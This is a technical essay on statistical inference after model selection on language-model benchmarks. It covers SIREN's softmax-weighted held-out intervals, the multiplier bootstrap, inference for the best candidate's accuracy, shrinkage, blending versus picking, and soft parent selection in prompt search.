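
A benchmark score usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The interval's coverage is the share of repetitions, each on a fresh set of items, in which it contains its reporting target. Coverage is close to 95% for a candidate that the developer fixed in advance, but it can be much lower after selection, for two reasons. The winner's score is too high on average, so the interval tends to be centered too high. The choice of winner also depends on the items, which adds variation that the usual standard error leaves out.

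### A wrong centre and a missing source of noise

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of centring the interval in the wrong place by simulating candidates that were all equally good, so hard and soft selection had the same target. They put the usual interval around the top score on 500 items, 2,000 times for each shortlist length. Coverage was 95.7% with one candidate and 49.3% with 50, and every interval that missed at 50 lay entirely above the true accuracy. A score of 50% or 60% on 500 items has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the interval extends about 4.3 points each way. The top score of 50 candidates was also 4.3 points too high on average, which is why about half of the intervals missed. The intervals were wide enough, since the standard error in the formula was 1.58 times the actual standard deviation of the top score. In the same setting, intervals centred on SIREN's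 held-out average had about 95% coverage.

Moving the interval's centre does not account for the variation that its standard error leaves out. In the SIREN example, A, B and C score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25 on the scoring part and 0.29, 0.30 and 0.25 on the held-out part, and the weighted average of the held-out scores at τ = 0.02 is 0.292. If B answers one more of the 500 held-out items correctly, the average rises by 0.07 points, which is 0.2 points times B's weight of 0.36. If B instead answers one more scoring item correctly, its weight rises by about 0.02 at the expense of A and C. The average then rises by 0.03 points, because B did better than the other two on the held-out part. A standard error computed from the held-out items alone omits this second effect.

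An interval computed from the spread of scores across ten partitions is too narrow, because all ten scores come from the same pool and their spread reflects only the choice of partition. Zhang and colleagues include a version of this method among those they compare with SIREN. For a single frozen candidate with an accuracy of 0.30 and a pool of 1,000 items, the interval extends about 1.0 point either side of the average, while the standard error of the average is 1.5 points. It would contain the true accuracy only about half the time.

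### Two terms for every item

SIREN's interval rests on a formula that adds up both effects for each item. Write s for the candidates' expected scores on the scoring part, t for their expected scores on the held-out part, and S and T for the scores they actually get. The selector g turns S into weights, and q = g(s) are the weights it would give without noise. The figure from one partition is Y = g(S)·T, and to a first approximation

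Y − E[Y] ≈ q·(T − t) + t·Dg(s)(S − s)

The first term is the noise in the held-out scores, weighted by q. The second is the noise in the scoring part, which passes through the selector's derivative Dg and moves the weights. For softmax, Dg is the Jacobian (diag(q) − qqᵀ)/τ, and the second term becomes

Σ q_k·(t_k − t̄)/τ × (S_k − s_k)

where t̄ is the weighted average of the expected held-out scores. Noise in candidate k's score therefore matters in proportion to how far k's accuracy lies from the average. If all candidates are equally good, this term is zero, since moving weight between them changes nothing.

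Each score is an average over items, so the whole expression can be regrouped by item. The contribution of item i is

ψ_i = (1/R) Σ_r [ q_r·Γ^T_ir + T_r·Dg(S_r)Γ^S_ir ]

Here Γ^T_ir is the item's marks for the K candidates minus their averages on the held-out part of partition r, with the difference multiplied by M and divided by the size of that part. It is zero if partition r does not hold the item out. Γ^S_ir is defined the same way for the scoring part. SIREN's estimate is approximately its target plus the average of the M contributions ψ_i. The items are independent, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the ψ_i divided by √M.

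At τ = 0.02, the second term adds about 10% to the variance if the candidates' errors are independent, but only about 3% if their marks have a correlation of 0.5, because an item that everyone gets right raises all the scores together and does not change the weights.

### What smoothness contributes

The proof depends on the approximation being good enough. Taylor's theorem says that if g has bounded second derivatives, then

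g(s + h) = g(s) + Dg(s)h + an error of at most C|h|²

The noise h in the scores is about 1/√M in size, so the error is about 1/M. The product of the two noises, (S − s) and (T − t), is also about 1/M. Both are negligible next to the main terms, which are about 1/√M and linear in the item marks.

This argument fails for argmax at a tie, where an arbitrarily small h can move all the weight from one candidate to another, so no constant C exists. It holds away from a tie, because the weights are constant near s. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that argmax needs either smoothing or an additional condition that the winner leads by a clear margin.

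The constant C grows as the temperature falls. The second derivative of softmax is of order 1/τ², so the ratio of the neglected error to the second term is roughly the standard error divided by the temperature. This ratio is small when the temperature is five standard errors. When the temperature is one standard error, the neglected error is about as large as the second term, so the formula poorly predicts how the weights move, although the error in the total may still be small if the candidates are close in accuracy.

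### One random multiplier per item

To get an interval from the contributions, Zhang and colleagues use a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, a way of imitating fresh pools without scoring anything again. It draws a random number ζ_i from the standard normal distribution for each of the M items and computes

G = (1/√M) Σ ζ_i·(ψ_i − ψ̄)

where ψ̄ is the average contribution. Repeating this, 2,000 times in their main experiments, gives a collection of values of G whose spread imitates the sampling error of the estimate, multiplied by √M. The range that holds the middle 95% of them, divided by √M, gives the interval.

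Each item gets one multiplier, used across all partitions, because the same item appears in every partition. Over ten partitions, an item may be in the scoring part six times and in the held-out part four times, and ψ_i already combines all ten appearances. Drawing a separate multiplier for each partition would treat those appearances as independent observations.

For a single figure, the bootstrap has no advantage over the simpler formula, SD(ψ)/√M, and the two gave almost the same intervals in the simulations. The bootstrap is useful when a developer reports many figures together, such as several systems at several search budgets. Using the same ζ_i for every system accounts for all of them answering the same items. The largest |G| over the whole set then gives a margin that covers all the figures at once.

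The same draws give intervals for differences between systems that the developer chose in advance to compare. Fava warns, from the more general theory of repeated splits, that when an analyst compares two models, intervals based on the normal approximation can contain the true difference less often than their stated level. He builds a separate method for that case. If two systems give nearly the same answers, their contributions cancel almost exactly, and the difference consists mostly of the small terms that the approximation drops.

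### Do the intervals reach 95%?

Study A simulated benchmarks in which each item's random difficulty and each candidate's quality determine the chance of a right answer. The pools had between 100 and 2,000 items, the shortlists had 2, 5 or 10 candidates with accuracies between 50% and about 56%, and the selector was softmax at τ = 0.1 with five partitions. Each setting had 2,000 trials, and a separate 3,000 runs supplied the true target. Coverage ranged from 93.9% to 95.9%. With 2,000 trials, a method with exactly 95% coverage would typically show between about 94% and 96%, so these results show no clear fault in the method.

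Coverage stayed within 1.1 points of 95% even in the smallest pools, which are the hardest test. With 100 items, the scoring part has 50, the standard error of a score is about 7 points, and the temperature is only 1.4 standard errors. However, the candidates were close in accuracy, which keeps the second term small. Study A does not test a sharp selector with candidates that differ a lot.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the multiplier bootstrap with resampling the pool with replacement and rerunning the whole procedure. The interval widths were within 0.8% of each other. For a pool of 500 items, the multiplier bootstrap took 7.5 milliseconds and the full rerun took 281 milliseconds.

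Another check used SIREN's estimate and varied only the standard error. When the standard error included only the held-out term, coverage fell as low as 91.7% at some gaps in quality, and the stated standard error was as small as 0.88 times the true one. At that worst point, the omitted scoring term accounted for almost a quarter of the variance. With both terms, coverage was between 94.3% and 95.8%.

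These simulations generate right and wrong answers from a formula, but one test used real answers. Zhang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 1,001 law questions ten times under each of five configurations, with random sampling. In 11.6% of question-configuration pairs, the ten answers included both right and wrong ones. Coverage over repeated draws from these 50,050 answers was 95.05%, whether a mark came from one answer or from the average of two. The method needs no change to handle this extra randomness, because it keeps all the answers to a question together in that question's contribution.

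### What happens to argmax near a tie

Study B repeats the test with two candidates, 500 items and five partitions, and compares argmax with softmax at τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 gaps in quality between the candidates and judged each method against its own target, the average figure it would report over many pools. The table shows six of these gaps, and its first column converts the study's quality scale into accuracy.

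| Gap in true accuracy (points) | Argmax coverage | Softmax coverage | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| 1.1 | 93.1% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.8 | 91.1% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| 2.8 | 91.1% | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| 3.7 | 89.8% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| 5.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 93.5% |

Softmax coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% over all 17 gaps. Argmax coverage was worst at gaps of about 4 to 5.5 points and recovered at about 6. At an exact tie, a wrong pick loses nothing, so it hardly adds to the variation of the reported figure. At a large gap, wrong picks almost never happen. At gaps in between, the winner still changes from pool to pool, and each change moves the figure by several points.

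The bootstrap misses this variation because argmax has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the second term of ψ_i is zero for every item. The computed standard deviation stayed near 2.2 points at every gap, while the true standard deviation rose from about 2.3 points at a tie to 2.7 at a gap of about 4.6 points. The bootstrap therefore missed up to 15% of the true value. This is enough to explain the result, because an interval that reaches 0.85 × 1.96 = 1.67 true standard errors each way contains its target about 90% of the time.

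Since the loss of coverage is limited to a range of gaps, one might use argmax when the winner is stable and softmax otherwise. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a rule that keeps argmax if no more than 10% of the partitions have a different winner from the majority. Near a tie, it recovered two to four points of coverage, but not all of the loss (last column of the table). With five partitions, one partition with a different winner is already 20%, so the rule keeps argmax exactly when all five have the same winner. Even if the two candidates are equally good, that happens in about a third of pools. The rule also creates a jump where it switches between the two selectors, which the smoothness argument does not cover.

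Softmax achieved its coverage without wider intervals. At a gap of about 7 points, its intervals were 11% narrower than those of argmax, partly because it averages over two candidates. The drawback is that the interval describes this average rather than the score of a single candidate.

### What the interval covers

SIREN's interval targets the expected accuracy of a candidate drawn at random with the softmax weights, where the weights come from a scoring part of the stated size and the average is over many possible pools. The best candidate's accuracy can lie well outside this interval. At τ = 1, the target for A, B and C is 28.0%, while A's accuracy is 30%. With a pool of 1,000 items and ten partitions, the interval extends about 1.7 points each way and would contain A's accuracy in little more than a third of repetitions. With 10,000 items, it would almost never contain A's accuracy.

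The target is also an average over pools, and a developer may care more about the weights that this pool produced. Lei presents central limit theorems for both kinds of target in cross-validation and gives a condition under which they agree. Fava uses the second kind, the accuracy of the models actually trained on the splits. The right standard error depends on the target. If the target changes with the weights, variation in the weights is not an error, and the held-out term is enough. If the target is the average over pools, leaving out the scoring term makes the intervals too short.

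A developer who only wants an interval for the accuracy of a hard pick can still get one. With a single partition, the pick depends only on the scoring part, so the usual interval around the pick's score on the held-out part is valid even if there is a tie.

The theorem behind SIREN's interval has several conditions, and a developer can check most of them:

- The search froze the shortlist before the pool came into use, and the pool shares no items with the search.
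- The number of candidates K and the number of partitions R stay fixed while the number of items M grows.
- Items are independent of each other.
- The selector stays the same as M grows, with bounded derivatives, which for softmax means a fixed temperature.

Groups of questions about one passage violate the third condition. The natural fix is to sum the contributions within each passage and draw one multiplier per passage. Because of the first condition, the interval does not account for how the result would change if the developer reran the search and got a different shortlist.

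The fourth condition rules out shrinking the temperature τ as items accumulate, which would be the most appealing way to make the target more useful. With a shrinking temperature, the soft rule would approach argmax and its expected accuracy would approach the best candidate's. The proof doesn't cover this case because the derivatives of softmax grow without limit as τ falls.

### Intervals for the accuracy of the best candidate

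The accuracy of the best candidate is a maximum, which has a kink where candidates tie for best. Suppose A and B are tied. If A improves slightly, the maximum rises by the same amount, but if A gets slightly worse, the maximum stays the same because B is as accurate as before. The usual standard errors come from approximating a function with a straight line near the true value, and no single line fits both sides of a kink. Medical statisticians faced the same problem when estimating how well patients would do if each received the best treatment for them, because for some patients the treatments are equally good.

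Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment strategy*, proposed an estimator that does not require the selected option to stabilize as more data arrive. It can be applied to choosing one overall winner from a shortlist.

1. Put the items in random order and use the first ℓ items to find the leading candidate.
2. Record the leader's mark on the next item, and divide it by an estimate of the standard deviation of its marks, made from the earlier items.
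3. Add that item to the earlier ones, find the leader again, and continue to the last item.
4. Add up the divided marks, and divide the total by the sum of the reciprocals of the standard deviations.

The result is a weighted average of marks, each from a candidate picked using only earlier items. Since the item being marked played no part in the pick, selection does not bias the mark upward. After step 2, every term has a variance of about one, whichever candidate leads. A version of the central limit theorem that allows each term to depend on earlier ones then shows that the sum approaches a normal distribution, even if the leader never stops switching between A and B.

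Luedtke and van der Laan explain that the usual confidence interval is not valid if one selects a model on each half of the data, scores it on the other half and averages the two scores. The two scores depend on each other in a complicated way, and when models tie for best, the selection does not settle on one of them as the data grow. Selecting on one half and scoring on the other, without swapping, gives a valid interval, but it is about 1.4 times as wide as the one from their method.

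At an exact tie, the interval's coverage of the best candidate's accuracy approaches 95% as the number of items grows. If one candidate is clearly best, the interval becomes as narrow as if the developer had known the winner from the start. Most importantly, the average regret of the successive picks must be small compared with the standard error. For A, B and C with 1,000 items, the first 100 of which are used only to choose the first leader, the average regret is about half a point and the standard error about 1.5 points. The estimate is then about half a point too low on average, and coverage of A's accuracy is about 94%.

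The lower end of the interval is a valid lower bound on the best candidate's accuracy even without that condition, because no pick is better than the best candidate and bad picks can only lower the estimate. Lei describes a similar one-sided guarantee for estimates that are stable but have no fixed limit. Under a slightly different condition, Luedtke and van der Laan's interval also covers the accuracy of the candidate that scores highest on the full data, which is usually the one the developer ships.

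The method's drawback for benchmark work is that its answer depends on the random order of the items, so two teams with the same stored marks can publish different intervals. Fava mentions a proposal to repeat the procedure in several orders and take the median. The original authors were concerned about the computation needed to fit a new model at every step, but with frozen candidates and stored answers, each step only requires a new ranking. *Parametric-Rate Inference for One-Sided Differentiable Parameters* (2016) points out that the same estimator can also work when the data come from a sequential experiment, and when the tied candidates have different variances.

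### Smoothing the maximum

Softmax can also serve as a stand-in for the maximum itself. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, replace the highest value with the soft average Σ q_k s_k and lower the temperature as the data grow. The soft average is smooth, and its rate of change with respect to candidate k's score is

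q_k + q_k(s_k − s̄)/τ

where s̄ is the soft average. These are the same two parts as in SIREN's expansion, the direct effect of a score and its effect through the weights.

If all K candidates have the same accuracy, their soft average equals that accuracy, so smoothing adds no bias. Log-sum-exp, which earlier work often used, would overshoot by τ log K. The soft average is biased when candidates are close but unequal. For two candidates with a gap d, it falls short of the maximum by d/(1 + exp(d/τ)), which is largest, at 0.28τ, when the gap is about 1.3 times the temperature τ.

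For an interval to be valid, the shortfall must be small compared with the standard error, which shrinks like 1/√n with n observations. If the shortfall shrinks like the temperature τ, then τ has to fall faster than 1/√n, which makes the function too sharp for the rest of the argument. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this by assuming that few patients have gaps that are very small but not zero. If the density of the gaps just above zero is bounded, the average shortfall shrinks like τ² instead of τ, so τ can fall more slowly than n^(−1/2), as long as it falls faster than n^(−1/4). With any such temperature, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, even if the treatments are exactly tied for a large share of patients, and the interval covers the value of always choosing the best treatment.

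Their assumption suits a system that chooses a model separately for each question, since the gaps then vary over questions and the near-ties average out. A single choice from a shortlist has only one gap. The theorem still holds for any fixed gap, including zero, but the number of items required depends on the gap. With two candidates, 10,000 items, a permitted temperature of n^(−1/3), or 0.046, and a true gap of 5.9 points, the soft average falls short of the better candidate's accuracy by 1.3 points, almost three times the standard error of a score. That shortfall makes the interval invalid, although an exact tie would be harmless at the same settings.

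Luedtke and van der Laan describe a limit on all methods of this kind, due to Hirano and Porter. No regular estimator of the best value exists when candidates tie for best. An estimator is regular if its error keeps the same large-sample distribution when the truth shifts by an amount comparable to the standard error. A method's coverage can approach 95% for each fixed set of accuracies as the number of items grows, but at any given number of items it may still fall below 95% for some gaps between candidates. Intervals that cover all candidates at once, such as the Bonferroni interval, avoid the problem by being wider than most cases need.

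Two recent proposals try to detect ties from the data. Berman and colleagues first test whether two options are close and then choose the margin of error accordingly, with a special value for the kink. Their guarantee also holds for each fixed pair of true values. *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals* (2026) estimates which options are nearly the best and adjusts the margin to that set. In its simulation with 20 policies, eight of them tied for the best, the usual lower bound based on the selected policy covered the best value much less than 90% of the time. A bound designed to hold for all 20 policies at once covered it 100% of the time, so it was much too cautious. The adaptive bound stayed near its nominal level with one, two, four or eight tied policies, and came closer to it when the sample grew from 500 to 1,000.

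## When does a mixture do better than the single top candidate?

A developer who ships one candidate and cares only about its average accuracy can't gain by choosing at random. Let m_k be the accuracy that the developer expects of candidate k, given its score and everything else known about it. A draw with weights q_k then has an expected accuracy of

Σ q_k m_k ≤ max m_k

because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. The expression is linear in the weights, so moving weight to the candidate with the highest m_k never lowers it. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, give the same result for a planner who can offer a treatment to any share of a population. A planner who wants the lowest average regret should treat everyone if the expected effect is positive and no one if it is negative. A split does equally well only when the expected effect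 is exactly zero.

The best estimate of m_k is usually less extreme than the score, because part of a high score is luck. Suppose the true accuracies of candidates like these vary around a mean μ with variance v, and the errors are normal with standard error SE_k. Then

m_k = μ + (v/(v + SE_k²))·(s_k − μ)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. If all candidates answer the same number of items and the developer has no earlier reason to prefer any of them, the formula moves every score the same fraction of the way towards μ. The order doesn't change, so the top scorer also has the highest expected accuracy.

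In the running example, A, B and C scored 0.296, 0.306 and 0.242 on 500 items. If candidates of this kind typically have accuracies around 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula gives expected accuracies of 0.288, 0.293 and 0.261. Drawing one candidate with the softmax weights of 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02 has an expected accuracy of 0.290, slightly below the 0.293 from shipping B. A is actually the better model, so the draw would do slightly better than B here, but the developer can't know that. Over many sets of 500 items, the draw loses 0.7 points on average and argmax loses 0.42.

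Part of the loss comes from the weak candidate, C. When the scores equal the true accuracies, softmax at τ = 0.02 gives B a weight of 0.36 and C a weight of 0.05. The weight on B lowers the expected accuracy by 0.36 points. The weight on C is much smaller but lowers it by another 0.24 points, because C is five points behind.

No softmax temperature can give lower average regret than argmax here, whatever the three accuracies are. Softmax ignores candidate names, so its average regret is the same however the accuracies are assigned to the candidates, including at random. Under random assignment, choosing the top scorer is always best, because a higher score makes a higher accuracy more likely. So argmax has the lowest average regret of any rule that ignores names, provided the errors are independent and every candidate answers equally many items.

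### Scores with unequal noise

The top scorer can be the wrong choice when some candidates have answered fewer items than others. Suppose the developer has time to run a fourth candidate, D, on only 50 items. D gets 17 right, a score of 0.34, which is 3.4 points above B's. Its standard error is 6.5 points, so the formula keeps only 9% of D's distance from the mean, compared with 49% for the others. D's expected accuracy is therefore 0.285, below both B's and A's.

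Softmax at τ = 0.02 still gives D 5.5 times the weight of B, because it uses only the scores and not their standard errors. The developer should shrink the scores first, then choose the candidate with the highest result.

The result depends on v, which the developer has to estimate or assume. If true accuracies vary a lot, a score of 0.34 is more likely to reflect a strong candidate. With the same mean of 0.28, D overtakes B when the standard deviation of the true accuracies is above about 5 points. Developers usually estimate v by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the scores, but this is very rough with three or four candidates. Running D on the other 450 items would give a better answer than any assumption about v.

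Candidates that answered the same number of items can also change order if we expected different scores from them before testing. A prompt that an expert wrote for the task may deserve a higher μ than one of a hundred automatic rewrites. The linearity argument still holds, but the candidate with the highest m_k may have scored slightly lower than the top scorer.

### Averaging predictions

The linearity argument assumes that only one candidate answers each request. If the product instead combines the candidates' outputs, the error of the combined output can be lower than that of every candidate. Ohn and colleagues treat selection as the extreme case of aggregation, in which one model gets all the weight.

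The gain comes from the shape of the loss function, which measures how bad an error is. Suppose that each candidate predicts a number f_k, that the blend predicts their weighted average f̄ = Σ q_k f_k, and that the loss ℓ is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards. A convex curve lies above its tangent at any point. With c for the slope of the tangent at f̄,

ℓ(f_k) ≥ ℓ(f̄) + c·(f_k − f̄)

Multiplying by q_k and adding up over the candidates removes the last term, because the weighted deviations from f̄ sum to zero. This leaves Jensen's inequality:

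ℓ(Σ q_k f_k) ≤ Σ q_k ℓ(f_k)

The blend therefore never has a higher loss than a random draw with the same weights. For squared error against an outcome y, the size of the gain is exact:

(f̄ − y)² = Σ q_k (f_k − y)² − Σ q_k (f_k − f̄)²

The last sum measures how much the candidates disagree. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 that a loan applicant will repay, and the applicant does repay. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The blended prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The gain of 0.04 would be the same if the applicant defaulted, because it depends only on the two predictions.

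A blend of two models beats the better one only if the models disagree enough to offset the weaker model's extra error. Let L₁ and L₂ be their average squared errors, with L₁ the lower, and let D² be the average squared difference between their predictions. An equal blend has an error of (L₁ + L₂)/2 − D²/4, which is below L₁ when D² is more than twice L₂ − L₁. If the two models are equally good, any disagreement makes the blend better than either.

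Models with similar overall accuracy often give conflicting predictions for the same people. Researchers have observed this in credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents ways to reduce these conflicts, and its main method goes further than averaging. It finds the two models that disagree most on validation data, checks which does worse on the disputed cases, and corrects that model's predictions there. This greatly reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. However, neither averaging nor reconciling models removes an error they share, because they don't disagree about it.

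### How much faster averaging learns

Averaging can also need far less data than choosing, as in the result of Rigollet and Tsybakov on squared error described earlier. The excess error is the squared error of the final prediction minus that of the best of K functions, given n noisy observations. If the functions have a root-mean-square size of at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, picking the function with the lowest observed error has an expected excess of at most

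4σ·√(2 log K/n)

No other way of picking one function, including rules that penalise complex functions, improves on this rate in the worst case. Averaging with exponential weights reduces the bound to

4σ²·log K/n

With three functions, 500 observations and σ = 0.5, the bound for picking is 0.13 and the bound for averaging is 0.0022.

For example, suppose one function always predicts +1, another always predicts −1, and the true value is a small positive number ε. The first function is better, with an error of (1 − ε)² against (1 + ε)², a difference of 4ε. If ε is much smaller than σ/√n, we can't tell from the data which function is better, and a rule that picks one will often pick the worse one, which increases the error by 4ε. The equal blend predicts zero, and its error of ε² is far lower than either function's.

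The argument extends to functions that are closer together. If their predictions differ by D on average, in the root-mean-square sense, the noise in the comparison of their errors has a standard deviation of 2σD/√n. A gap in error of about that size is hard to detect, so the wrong pick can lose about that much. An equal blend loses only half the gap and gains D²/4 from the disagreement, for a net loss of

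σD/√n − D²/4

The mixture's net loss is never more than σ²/n, whatever the distance D between the functions. When the functions are far apart, the gain from blending exceeds the loss, and when they are close together, the loss is small. A rule that picks one function has no such gain, and its possible loss keeps growing with D.

The slow rate for picking is a worst case, and the difference in ordinary problems is much smaller. Chetverikov ran simulations that fit a curve with polynomials of different lengths. For one curve with 500 observations, the exponentially weighted average had an error of 0.092, compared with 0.098 for the polynomial that cross-validation picked. With 1,000 observations, the errors were 0.067 and 0.072. In *Ordered Smoothers With Exponential Weighting*, Chernousova, Golubev and Krymova (2012) found almost no difference in simulations with smoothing splines, flexible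 curves controlled by a single smoothing parameter. Exponential weighting was usually better only when the best achievable error was about as large as the noise variance of a single observation.

These results are compatible with the theorem, since the worst case needs functions that differ widely and are almost equally wrong. Splines with neighbouring smoothing parameters give nearly the same predictions, so averaging them gains little. Chernousova and colleagues also found that the best temperature was about a quarter of the lowest one their theorem allows, so the guarantee applies to weights spread more evenly than the ones that worked best.

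### Which language-model outputs can a developer average?

Averaging works when the candidates return probabilities. For example, a developer can average several models' probabilities that an email is fraudulent, or their probabilities for the four options of a multiple-choice question. Jensen's inequality applies if the loss is the squared error of those probabilities.

It also applies to log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The fast rate then has a short proof that needs no assumption about noise. Start with equal weights on K candidates, and after each item multiply each candidate's weight by the probability that it gave to the correct answer. The blend's probability for the whole sequence of n correct answers is the average of the K candidates' probabilities for that sequence, so it is at least 1/K times the best candidate's. Taking logarithms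 and dividing by n gives

loss of the blend ≤ loss of the best candidate + (log K)/n

These weights are the Bayesian weights described earlier, with a temperature of 1/n. If the candidates share a vocabulary, the method can also generate text by averaging their probabilities for the next word. The proof guarantees a low log loss on the text that the developer scores, but not a higher share of right answers.

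Most benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, and Jensen's inequality does not apply to a vote scored this way. Suppose three models each answer two thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and each is wrong on a different third. A majority vote is then right every time. If each model is instead right on only a different third, the vote is always wrong. Picking one of the models at random gives an accuracy of two thirds in the first case and one third in the second, so voting can raise or lower accuracy by a third of the questions.

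Essays, computer code and long chains of actions have no obvious average. A developer can ask another model to merge several drafts, but the merging system is a new candidate with its own accuracy, and the developer has to score it like any other. Blending also means running several candidates on every request. For most language-model products, the realistic choice is therefore which candidate answers each request, and if only average accuracy matters, the linearity argument supports using a single candidate.

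### When large losses count for more

Average regret is the same for a rule that always loses one point and a rule that loses ten points one time in ten. A developer may prefer the steady loss. Kitagawa and colleagues study a planner with this preference, who minimises the average of squared regret.

In their set-up, an experiment estimates the effect d of a treatment on a large population, and the planner then treats a share δ of that population. If d is positive, the regret is d(1 − δ), the benefit that untreated people miss. If d is negative, it is |d|·δ. Mean squared regret equals the square of mean regret plus the variance of regret across repeated experiments, so this criterion penalises rules whose results vary widely from sample to sample.

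Given the data, the best share minimises the expected value of d²(1 − δ)² when d is positive and d²δ² when it is negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives

δ = E[d²·1{d ≥ 0}]/E[d²]

where 1{d ≥ 0} is one if the treatment helps and zero if it harms. The share lies strictly between zero and one unless the data rule out one of the two. It also depends on what the planner believed before the experiment. Kitagawa and colleagues avoid this by looking for the rule whose largest average squared regret, over all possible effects, is as low as possible. The hardest case turns out to be an effect of either +a or −a standard errors, each equally likely. In that case d² cancels and the best share is the probability that the effect is positive. If z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the odds of a positive effect are exp(2az), so

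δ = 1/(1 + exp(−2az)), with a ≈ 1.23

For two candidates, this is softmax with a temperature equal to the standard error of the difference between their scores, divided by 2.46. In the example, the temperature is 0.012 if the errors of A and B are independent and about 0.008 if their marks have a correlation of 0.5. These are close to the 0.013 and 0.009, respectively, that match win frequencies over half partitions. B's lead of five correct answers is 0.35 standard errors, so B gets 70% of requests and A gets 30%.

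Kitagawa and colleagues compare their rule with the usual one in a simulation where the true effect is 1 and the experiment gives a single estimate with a standard error of 1. The usual rule treats everyone if the estimate is positive.

| | All or nothing | Fractional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.365 | 0.270 |
| Average squared regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |

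The all-or-nothing rule loses the whole benefit in 16% of experiments, while the fractional rule loses more than 95% of it in 1.4%, but the fractional rule's average regret is almost a third higher. The differences are smaller for A and B, whose true gap is only a third of a standard error. Over repeated sets of 500 items, the fractional rule has an average regret of 0.39 points, compared with 0.36 for the all-or-nothing rule, and its average squared regret is 28% lower.

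A mixture helps only if the developer splits requests among the candidates. If the developer instead draws one candidate at random for all users, the expected squared regret is Σ q_k E[r_k²], where r_k is the regret of shipping candidate k. This is again linear in the weights, so shipping the candidate with the lowest E[r_k²] is always at least as good as drawing one. Developers can split requests between two language models by running them side by side, but users may notice inconsistent answers. The theorem covers only two options, so it doesn't show that softmax is the best rule for a longer shortlist.

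A developer who ships one model can still use δ to describe the evidence. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest reporting it in place of a p-value, as a measure of how strongly the data favour one option. In their example, δ is 54% with 100 successes and 99 failures, and 46% if one success becomes a failure. The same change would make the usual rule switch from treating everyone to treating no one.

Differences between users can also justify a split, even with unlimited data. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) shows that a planner who dislikes unequal regret will often prefer a fractional rule when the treatment's effect varies among people whom the planner can't tell apart. In the earlier example, A answers 40% of mathematics questions and 20% of law questions correctly, and B answers 28% and 30%. If half the users ask about each subject, shipping A leaves law users with 10 points of regret and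 mathematics users with none. Minimising the average squared regret sends 59% of all requests to A, which leaves mathematics users with 4.9 points and law users with 5.9. Average regret rises from 5.0 points to 5.4. A product that can recognise the subject should send mathematics to A and law to B, leaving no one with regret.

### Weights that steer a search

Soft weights are most clearly useful while a search is still running. An automated prompt search repeatedly picks an existing prompt as a parent and asks a language model to rewrite it. The parent's own accuracy matters less than the accuracy of the best prompt that will descend from it, and dropping a parent early may cut off a promising line.

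An example shows how much a search can lose this way. Suppose A and B have true accuracies of 0.30 and 0.29, and rewriting each has an independent 50% chance of eventually adding five points and otherwise adds nothing. A search that rewrites only A ends at 0.35 or 0.30, an average of 0.325. A search that divides its rewrites between A and B ends at 0.35 if A can improve, at 0.34 if only B can, and at 0.30 if neither can, an average of 0.335. The gain of one point is as large as A's lead over B. This assumes that half of the rewrites are enough to find an improvement. With a very small budget, dividing the rewrites could mean finding none.

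*GEPA* (2025), which introduced a widely used prompt optimiser, similarly argues that always choosing the best prompt as the parent often leaves the search stuck on one strategy, using up its budget without learning new ones. GEPA instead keeps the prompts that achieve the highest score on at least one training example, removes redundant ones, and samples a parent from the rest in proportion to the number of examples on which it has the highest score. A prompt with a low average score can therefore stay in use because it handles a few hard examples that the others miss.

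*SePO* (2026) uses softmax instead, with a temperature equal to two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, but never less than 0.05. It then divides each prompt's weight by (1 + c)^0.4, where c is the number of rewrites the prompt has already produced. For scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25, the temperature is 0.05 and the weights of A, B and C are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. If A has already produced five rewrites and the others none, the weights become 0.29, 0.49 and 0.22. The temperature does not fall as the number of items grows, so even a clearly inferior prompt keeps a real chance of producing the next rewrite, which is reasonable in a search but would be wasteful in a product.

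The experimental evidence for soft parent selection is limited. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a system that evolves computer programs, compared weighted sampling with always rewriting the best program and with always rewriting the original one. Weighted sampling did best on all tasks. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares four rules on a question-answering benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark. It criticizes GEPA's way of counting wins because two near-copies that solve the same examples both get full credit for them. Its own rule keeps a program only if it solves examples that the programs already kept do not, and favours those that add the most. Each rule had only one search of 100 steps on each benchmark, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a rule from luck.

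Soft sampling matters less when a search can recover the candidates it drops. That may be why taking the top few models did about as well as soft sampling in Éltető and colleagues' ATLAS. ATLAS trains all its models from scratch in every round, so a kind of model that is dropped in one round can return in the next. A prompt search that always rewrites the current best prompt has no such way to recover the lines of prompts it drops.

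Once the search ends, candidates no longer produce descendants, so the reason for soft weights disappears. *AdaGEPA* (2026), an extension of GEPA, keeps every fully scored prompt in its pool during the search and samples parents with soft weights, but at the end it returns the single prompt with the highest average score.

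## What have experiments on language-model benchmarks found?

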